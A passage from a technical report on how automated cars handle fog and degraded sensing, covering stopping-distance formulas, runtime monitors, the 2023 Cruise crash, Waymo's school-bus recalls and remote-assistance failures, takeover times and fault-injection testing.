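*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*b*ₗ) + Δ

where *b* is the braking the car can achieve on that surface, *v*ₗ and *b*ₗ are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead, and Δ is an extra margin. The margin grows only slightly when visibility falls a little, and much more when it falls severely.

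Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 5 m/s². With a half-second reaction time, the gap needs to be 25 metres plus the margin. If a wetter road reduces the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², the required gap rises to 35 metres plus the margin.

A car in fog has to obey the sight-distance limit as well as keep this gap, because the gap alone can allow too high a speed. With a detection distance of 30 metres, the car could follow at 20 m/s on a dry road with a gap of 25 metres, although the sight-distance rule allows only 15 m/s. The gap formula assumes that the car ahead will take 25 metres to brake to a stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry instead, it stops almost at once, and the car behind needs 50 metres to stop.

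### Hazards that nothing has detected yet

A car that can stop within the distance it sees could still hit someone who steps into the road closer than that. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculated how slowly an automated car would have to pass a parked camper van in case a child was standing behind it. Under their rule, the car must be able to stop before the point where the child would enter its path, but only if the child could get there before the front of the car has passed.

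The simulations used a pedestrian walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², none of which is a worst case. On a 50 km/h street with 1 metre between the car and the van, the car had to start slowing about 20 metres before the van, and its speed limit briefly fell below 1 m/s. In a second simulation, a car passed 32.5 centimetres from three vans on a 30 km/h street. The trip took 16.8 seconds if the car ignored hidden pedestrians, 29.1 seconds with the values above, and 76 seconds if it allowed for slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

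Mobileye has called slowing down for every possible hidden pedestrian "too defensive", and few human drivers do it. But choosing a higher speed means accepting some collisions that a slower car would avoid. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make that choice alone. Fog makes the choice harder because it can hide a pedestrian standing in the open, so the car can't slow down only where an object blocks the view.

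A car can also pass further from parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues point out that this can greatly reduce the need to slow down, because a pedestrian then takes longer to reach the car's path. To do this, the car needs a clear view of the oncoming lane, which it may not have in fog.

### Backup parts and independent checks

All these responses assume that the car can still brake, steer and compute. *Let's Talk Self-Driving's Waymo’s Backup Systems* describes a design with backup braking, steering and power. A secondary computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary has failed. Waymo (2026) compares its newer computer to two independent engines that normally share the work, either of which can take over if the other develops a fault. These backups do not help with fog, because both computers receive the same poor images.

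Developers do not need to duplicate everything. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* rates a car's remaining ability after a fault by the weakest part it needs, so a spare camera helps little if the only steering motor has failed. The method also checks each direction separately, because a car may keep enough sensors overall yet have none that cover the lane it must cross to pull over. In the paper's invented example, removing parts alone saved little, while moving and merging functions cut costs by up to 5.55 per cent and the design still passed the safety checks. The costs were also invented, so the percentage is weak evidence of what real cars would save.

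Duplicate computers also can't correct a bad planner, since both copies will make the same mistake. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains a design that uses different software for the backup. A high-performance controller normally drives the vehicle, and it is often a neural network whose safety nobody can guarantee. A monitor checks its output and can switch to a simpler controller that engineers trust, but it must do so while the simpler controller still has time to prevent a crash.

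For example, a monitor could enforce the sight-distance rule. If the planner requests 15 m/s on a dry road and the detection distance falls from 30 to 20 metres, the limit drops to 11.9 m/s and the monitor slows the car. The rule takes a few lines of code and is easy to verify, but it depends on an accurate detection distance *d*. If the monitor gets that value from a network that has failed to recognise the fog, it will allow 15 m/s.

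*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the approach to perception, where using different algorithms or kinds of sensor can reduce shared failures. A simple check might treat any solid-looking cluster of lidar points in the lane as an obstacle, without classifying it. This could detect objects missing from a neural network's training data, but it could also stop the car for an echo from the fog.

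Another safeguard covers planner failure. In each cycle, the planner can compute two paths, one that continues the trip and one that ends in a safe stop. The controller stores the stopping path and follows it if no valid new plan arrives. If the car accepts only plans that include a safe stop, it can reject a bad plan and still have the stopping path from the previous cycle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes related methods that check whether a fallback is feasible before the car begins a manoeuvre.

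A stored path goes out of date quickly, though, because another vehicle can move into it while the car is braking. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a minimal risk condition. A car that has lost all its sensors can still stop, but by that standard the stop is not a minimal risk manoeuvre.

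### Limits set before the trip

Operators can avoid some of these situations by keeping cars off the road in bad conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's transport regulator, says that the company's operating domain includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Within that domain, Waymo can restrict service by area, time of day, road feature or weather. The cars also tend to drive more slowly in heavier fog or rain.

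Waymo therefore had permission to drive through the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November 2026, but permission did not mean that the cars could cope with its effects. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets before the company suspended service. Waymo had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. (Floodwater had also featured in one of the robotaxi recalls discussed later.)

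Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, pausing Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because severe rain and unusually high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid non-essential travel.

Pausing service before a storm prevents cars from getting stranded, but it also cancels trips that might have gone well. In January 2026, Waymo was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four states. If a quarter of them were in the Bay Area, a one-day pause there would cancel about 16,000 trips. A pause could also reduce safety if some of those passengers drive themselves through the storm instead. And a regional forecast won't show a single fog bank or patch of smoke, so the car still needs its own responses.

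### The October 2023 Cruise crash

Pulling over makes sense only if the car understands its surroundings well enough to move. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car then moved based on a mistaken understanding of its surroundings. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and included Exponent's findings in its filing.

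The car began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. At that moment the car's own body hid all but her raised leg from the lidars that tracked nearby objects. The collision software used the most recent tracking data to locate the impact and wrongly placed her at the side of the car. She was in front of it, and the left front wheel ran over her.

That error determined what the car did next. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a pullover into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the car's position as a stopping place. The car was stationary for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

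Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. Under ISO 21448, this was a performance insufficiency. The car had stopped reliably classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not matter because the collision software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person. The software had the wrong location for her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

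The car stopped only because the body of the woman it was dragging resisted its movement. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software recorded this as a malfunction and triggered a stop. The car's perception system, though far more sophisticated than this wheel measurement, had not protected her. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without the stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

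Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a collision a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. If it can't, it should wait briefly for remote assistance. In this case, a remote worker connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car had already started pulling over. Waiting would have blocked the lane a little longer. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them move off quickly, though this is an inference from the design.

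Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company said the car would have remained stationary with the new software. Remaining stationary would clearly have been the right response here, but it can also be dangerous.

### Cars that stop in live lanes

A car that stops in a traffic lane in fog becomes a hidden hazard for the vehicles behind it. Under road designers' assumptions about human drivers, someone who can see 50 metres ahead can stop in time only at 42 km/h or less. Many drivers go faster than that in fog, though hazard lights help. Hard braking can cause crashes even when visibility is good. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a Waymo car in Phoenix that braked suddenly for a cat, and several cars then ran into it and each other. No people were injured.

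*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of badly placed stops. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the lanes of narrow streets and could not clear the road. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and trams. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting.

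These reports prove that stopping can cause serious problems, but not how often it does. They come mainly from news coverage and public hearings, which leave out the many stops that caused no trouble. They also can't show what would have happened if the cars had kept moving with poor sensing.

Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in a live lane once a week and takes 20 minutes to clear. On average, two cars will be blocking a lane at any moment, and halving the clearance time would halve that number. But a single bank of fog can stop dozens of cars within minutes, far more than a recovery team sized for two can handle.

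The rules barely cover how a stopped car should start moving again. Kröger and Brettin report that the European regulation lets a car leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a person to be involved, so a car that stopped for a fog bank could keep blocking the lane after the fog cleared, until someone was free to deal with it.

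## When the fallback is a driver or a remote assistant

A car that can't continue normally may hand control to the driver or ask a remote assistant for advice. Either person has to make sense of a traffic scene within seconds. Driver-assistance and Level 3 systems rely on the driver, though only Level 3 lets the driver look away. Driverless cars can use remote assistance, but they have to stay safe on their own until an answer arrives.

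### How long a takeover lasts

Researchers usually measure takeover times in a driving simulator. The car drives itself until an alert sounds, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers at 70 mph on a simulated motorway with no hazard ahead, so the drivers could take their time. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest overall took 25.7 seconds.

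Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

Drivers can respond quickly but poorly. In a 2013 study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle acted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steady their steering. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels more than a kilometre in that time.

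At the same speed, a car travels 150 metres during a five-second takeover. If it kept that speed in fog with 100 metres of visibility, it would hit a stationary lorry 3.3 seconds after the lorry came into view, before the driver had finished taking over. The table applies the sight-distance rule to a car that can detect a hazard at 100 metres but starts braking, at 5 m/s², only after somebody has responded.

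| Time before braking starts | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds (automated braking) | 105 km/h |
| 2.7 seconds (average in Zhang and colleagues' review) | 75 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 55 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 33 km/h |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest driver in the 2017 experiment) | 14 km/h |

Even these speeds are too high for hazards that are hard to see. A pedestrian in a low-contrast coat may be visible in this fog only within about 59 metres, which lowers the limit for a five-second takeover to 35 km/h. A car that relies on its driver to brake must therefore slow down well before it requests a takeover, or keep braking for hazards itself until the driver is ready.

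### Why supervising is harder than driving

A driver using driver assistance should already be watching and may need to act without any alert. Staying watchful is demanding when there is little to do. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A driver supervising a reliable system has a similar task, but the signal might come only once in several months.

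Drivers also come to trust the system and relax after repeated uneventful trips. In a small study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for about a month. Those whose cars could steer as well as control their speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the study as at the start.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, then confronted them with an obstacle the system would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had apparently expected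 the car to deal with it.

This is a serious weakness for driver assistance in fog or glare. A camera that watches the driver's eyes can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, like the operator in the Tempe crash, but not one who is looking ahead and trusting the car. The driver may also have no way of knowing that the car's cameras see less than a person does, unless the car gives a warning. (The adequacy of Tesla's warnings is a matter for the later discussion of its crashes.)

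### The transition demand

Level 3 systems have a formal procedure for handing control to the driver. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. Since 2023, the regulation has allowed these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h.

To end automated driving, the system issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The request must become more insistent within four seconds, and the system has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the stop.

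At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed would travel 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. For an event the system can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The system may not be able to anticipate a fog bank. The regulation lets the car begin its stop immediately after a severe failure, but fog in front of working sensors does not count as one, so the system must detect that its sensing range has shrunk and compensate, for example by slowing down.

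Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s enters fog, issues a transition demand and slows at 2 m/s². After ten seconds it has covered 200 metres and slowed to 10 m/s, from which it can stop in about 13 metres. The lower speed makes the handover much safer, but the system has driven those 200 metres on degraded sensing. A transition demand is therefore only useful while the system's sensing is still good enough for it to drive without the driver's help.

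The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. These checks can identify a sleeping driver, but they may not identify one who is absorbed in a film, because that driver also blinks.

### What a remote assistant does

A driverless car has nobody inside who can take over. Instead, its software can send a question to a remote assistant, who supplies information or advice but does not steer or brake. The software might do this when it cannot confidently classify an object, when a lane is blocked, or when the developer wants a person to confirm its interpretation of a situation.

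Waymo has described its remote assistance as similar to phoning a friend. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, then answers a question or suggests a path. Waymo says the driving software treats the response as one more input and remains in control. If so, the developer decides in advance how much weight the response carries, and the software's design determines how dangerous a wrong one can be.

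Network delay matters less for remote assistance than it would for remote driving. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that the typical one-way delay was about 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those overseas. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 0.25 seconds. But the assistant also has to look at an unfamiliar scene, understand it and reply, which can take many seconds. A moving car can't wait that long for advice about an obstacle ahead, so most questions are useful only once it has slowed or stopped.

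Remote assistants receive the same camera images as the software, so they also lose any detail that fog or dirt has removed, and video compression may remove more. They may interpret the images better than the software does, for instance by recognising an unusual vehicle, but they cannot lean forward, open a window or wipe the lens. Unlike a driver in the car, they also haven't watched the scene develop.

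Outsiders have little data on how well remote assistance works. *Senate Report*, a School Bus Fleet article on an investigation by Markey, says that seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, would not disclose how often remote workers intervene. Each company set its own limit for how much delay is dangerous. Waymo was the only one with overseas assistants, and a substantial share of its workers had no US driving licence. Outsiders cannot calculate the workers' error rate without knowing how many questions the workers receive.

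### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the car passed close to children getting off. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

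Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems. A function in the software kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path instead of keeping it stopped.

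The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses, so their sensing had not failed. The error was in choosing what to do next, and duplicate cameras or a better fog detector would not have prevented it.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. It also argued that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians had worked normally throughout. Working sensors reduce the danger, but even a car with perfect sensors may not have time to stop for a child who runs out from behind a bus.

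In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether such behaviour was new or had always been present. If it was new, he argues, a safety record built with earlier software could not have predicted it. According to the recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July, so none of those miles tested the software that caused the problem.

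### Violations after the correction

The incidents continued after the correction. A spokesman for the school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The district had asked Waymo on 20 November, and again in January, to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving buses, but Waymo refused. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Any of these measures would have protected children before anyone found the fault.

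Waymo argued for continuing partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymos and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed. According to the recall report, Waymo reviewed human violation rates, but the report does not give them.

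### The wrong answer on 12 January

In the best-documented violation, on 12 January 2026, a remote worker wrongly answered "No". The immediate cause was different from the one in the recall report. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with no central divider. A school bus had stopped on the opposite side with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

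According to the NTSB, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it after the Waymo stopped. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road before the assistant replied. When the Waymo drove on, the car behind followed, and there was no crash.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and the Waymo had behaved better than those five until it received the worker's answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker was wrong. Strobing lights can be dark in a given video frame, and the worker may have looked too briefly or misunderstood the question. The worker was in the United States, so the use of overseas staff cannot explain the error.

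More important for the design is why one wrong answer was enough. Suppose the car's software put the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A car that drove on would then have about a one-in-three chance of illegally passing a school bus. If wrongly driving on does 50 times as much harm as wrongly waiting, the car should go only when the chance of an illegal pass is below 1 in 51. A single "No" would justify going only if workers were wrong less than about once in 450 questions. These numbers are invented, and the car's actual estimate is not public. Still, a developer could require much stronger evidence for an answer that makes the car less cautious. For example, the car could ask a second worker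 or wait until its cameras show the stop arm folding away.

The NTSB is still investigating this incident and others in Austin, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days later. Koopman expects the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, which will not be binding.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, about three-quarters of those the company owns. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

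The correction may still have done what it was designed to do. It addressed cars that moved off to avoid blocking other vehicles, and it could not have corrected the worker's answer on 12 January. If most of the later incidents began with a wrong answer or a missed signal, the recall may have fixed one fault and left others, though the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whichever fault is the cause.

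The total number of incidents is also confidential in NHTSA's filing, which lists only eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). News reports give 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and the Austin district later counted 24. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, but Koopman says the reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. A city may therefore report fewer violations because its buses have fewer cameras.

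In response to the new query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, repeats this statement without independent confirmation. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event listed in the recall report.

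If accurate, though, the statement is fairly good evidence of improvement. Between 1 December and mid-January, Austin's count rose by four in a little over four school weeks, or nearly one a week. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, excluding the summer holiday. If incidents were independent and Austin kept issuing citations in the same way, even a rate of one citation every seven weeks would give only about a 6 per cent chance of none in that time, so the true rate has probably fallen a long way. But the improvement came months after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, and as of mid-November NHTSA had not reached a conclusion.

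### The San Francisco power cut

A remote worker's correct answer is of little use if it arrives too late. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Torres (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' software already treated junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested a person's confirmation that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so the 7,000 successful crossings don't establish a failure rate. School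 Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of cars stalled, blocking emergency vehicles.

A simple model shows how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. Suppose 25 workers support 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. The workers can then answer 3,000 questions an hour. If each car normally sends one question an hour, about eight workers are busy at a time and replies are prompt.

Now suppose a power cut makes every car send a question after every five minutes of driving. The cars would send 12,000 questions an hour if they never had to wait. Since the workers can answer only 3,000, each car gets an answer every 20 minutes on average and spends 15 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 750 of the 1,000 cars are standing still. Doubling the number of workers would still leave 500 waiting. If the cars sent a question only after every 30 minutes of driving, the original 25 workers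 could keep up.

It therefore made sense for Waymo to change the software instead of adding staff. The company said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Dropping them removes both a bottleneck and a check on the software's decisions, so it is safe only where those decisions have proved reliable.

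Some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing cars in the right order is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Waymo eventually suspended service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in groups.

A shared cause can defeat remote assistance, just as it can defeat redundant sensors. A fog bank that stopped many cars at once would be harder to manage than a power cut, because the remote assistants would be trying to clear the backlog with foggy images.

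## Testing with injected faults, simulated weather and fog chambers

Developers can't wait for natural fog to test how a vehicle copes, so they create difficult conditions themselves. In fault injection, they deliberately corrupt, delay or remove sensor data or components to see how the system responds. They do most of this in computer simulations, where crashes injure nobody, and then check some of the results with real cars, artificial fog and dirty lenses.

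### One test from start to finish

The tester first runs a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping into the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, with clean sensor data. The tester then repeats the run with a disturbance of a chosen severity and everything else unchanged, so that any difference comes from the disturbance. An early example, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), calls the clean drives "golden runs". The researchers repeated these in the CARLA simulator with a failure such as blur, ice or a completely black image in every camera frame. The 2,700 runs added up to about 80 hours of simulated driving.

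The table shows what such a test might record, using invented detection distances and a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s².

| Run | Pedestrian first detected at | Speed at that moment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 60 m | 50 km/h | Stops with 34 m to spare |
| Moderate fog | 30 m | 50 km/h | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| Dense fog, car has not slowed | 15 m | 50 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h |
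| Dense fog, car has slowed | 15 m | 30 km/h | Stops with 4 m to spare |

Counting only collisions would show no difference between clear air and moderate fog, although the fog reduced the margin by 30 metres. The sensors performed equally badly in both dense-fog runs, and the car avoided a collision in one of them only because it had detected the fog and slowed down. A good test therefore also records when the car detected the degradation and what it did next. For driver assistance, the important figure is the time between the warning and the moment the driver has to act. For a driverless car, testers also need to check whether it stopped somewhere safe.

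Outcomes vary between runs, so testers repeat each test with different random seeds. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* saves the fault, its severity and the random seeds with every damaged frame. An engineer can then regenerate the exact images that caused a crash and check whether new software handles them.

### Imitating faults and weather

| Disturbance | How a tester produces it | What it imitates |
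|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | Withhold frames or repeat the last one | Loose cable, overloaded computer |
| Delay | Hold data back for a set time | Slow processing |
| Noise | Add random values to pixels or distances | Camera in the dark, interference |
| Blur | Average neighbouring pixels | Poor focus, vibration |
| Miscalibration | Rotate or shift the sensor's assumed position | A knock to the bracket |
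| Partial blockage | Paint over part of the image, delete a wedge of lidar points | Mud, ice, insects |
| Glare | Saturate a region and spread haze around it | Low sun, headlights |
| Rain | Add streaks and drops, remove distant lidar points | A shower, a wet lens |
| Fog | Fade each pixel towards grey according to its distance | Fog |

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers most of this list with 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault. *FaultGene* (2026) extends fault injection to the processors, flipping individual bits in them during hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real computing hardware to a simulated drive.

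Synthetic fog uses the same extinction coefficient, *β*, as the contrast formula. If a pixel has brightness *J* in clear air and shows something *d* metres away, and the fog itself has brightness *A*, the new brightness is

*I* = *J*·exp(−*βd*) + *A*·(1 − exp(−*βd*))

Suppose a coat has brightness 50 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the wall behind it has brightness 90. At 60 metres, the difference of 40 shrinks to about 7 when *β* is 0.03. When *β* is 0.06, it shrinks to about 1, which the camera's noise would hide.

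*Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds fog to Waymo's recordings at four levels, from "light" (*β* = 0.03) to "very heavy" (0.12). These two levels correspond to visibilities of about 130 and 33 metres under the 2 per cent definition. Meteorologists count any visibility below a kilometre as fog, so even this "light" fog is thick, and readers of a test report can learn little about the fog's density from the label alone.

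A simple method for lidar deletes points at random. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, keep a point at distance *d* with probability exp(−*αd*), where *α* sets the severity, and add false echoes close to the sensor. They chose this method because full physical models ran too slowly for use in a moving car. The formula treats all surfaces alike, but reflective signs keep far more of their lidar points in fog than duller surfaces do. Random deletion would therefore tend to make road signs too hard to detect and dark coats too easy.

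### Replay and closed-loop testing

In replay, also called open-loop testing, the software receives a recorded drive and testers compare its output with what the human driver did or where the objects really were. In closed-loop testing, the software's commands move the car, in a simulator or on a road, which changes what the sensors measure next.

Suppose blur makes a car steer one degree off course. At 50 km/h, it drifts 24 centimetres sideways each second. In replay, every new frame comes from the recorded car, which stayed in the middle of its lane, so the test keeps recording the same small error. In a closed loop, the car is about a metre off course after four seconds. Its camera now views the road from a position that was rare in training, so the next error may be larger. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)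 describes such cascading errors as a frequent problem in models that do well in replay.

Feedback can also make an error harmless even if it looks serious in replay, because the software may notice that the car is off-centre and steer back. Replay can therefore overstate or understate the effect of an error, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found both problems on a real road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 41 camera disturbances and 31 lidar disturbances, first to recorded data and then to live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat on a 30 km/h street with parked cars and no lane markings. One driving system steered from camera images, and the other detected obstacles with lidar and planned around them. Some disturbances that looked mild on recorded data made the car leave its lane or collide. Others badly damaged the software's output on recorded data but had little visible effect on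 the drive. The researchers conclude that scores on recorded data alone can't identify the most harmful disturbances. The street was only 450 metres long and the steering network was fairly simple, so larger modern systems may show a different pattern.

Replay tests can make a planner look competent even when it has no camera images. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that replacing a planner's camera images with blanks raised its collision rate on recorded scenes twentyfold, from 0.09 to 1.83 per cent. The planner still avoided a collision in 98 per cent of scenes. Each scene tests only about three seconds of driving, after which the recording puts the car back in a safe position. At the 1.83 per cent rate, a car that faced one scene after another would have a 97 per cent chance of crashing within ten minutes, assuming the risks were independent.

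The difference is clearest with delays, because a late command does harm only if the car has moved in the meantime. *SWIFT* (2026) reports tests on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, in which the car continued with its previous command until the new one took effect. The average driving score was 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second. With the 1-second delay, the car completed only 6 of 660 runs successfully.

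*Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, as about 150 metres long. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 11 seconds, barely longer than the ten seconds a Level 3 driver normally gets to respond to a transition demand. The routes can therefore test quick reactions but can hardly test a complete fallback.

The scoring can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight models. If fog made a model stop the car in the road, its comfort score would probably improve.

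### The corruption-error measure

A test at several severities produces many numbers, which researchers often reduce to one. The usual method comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection of artificially damaged photographs by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. For each type of disturbance, it adds up a model's error rates over all severities *s* and divides by the same sum for a baseline model:

CE = Σ *E*(model, *s*) / Σ *E*(baseline, *s*)

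The average over all types of disturbance is the mean corruption error. Suppose three systems miss the following percentages of pedestrians:

| System | Clear | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog | Sum over fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Model B | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 48 |

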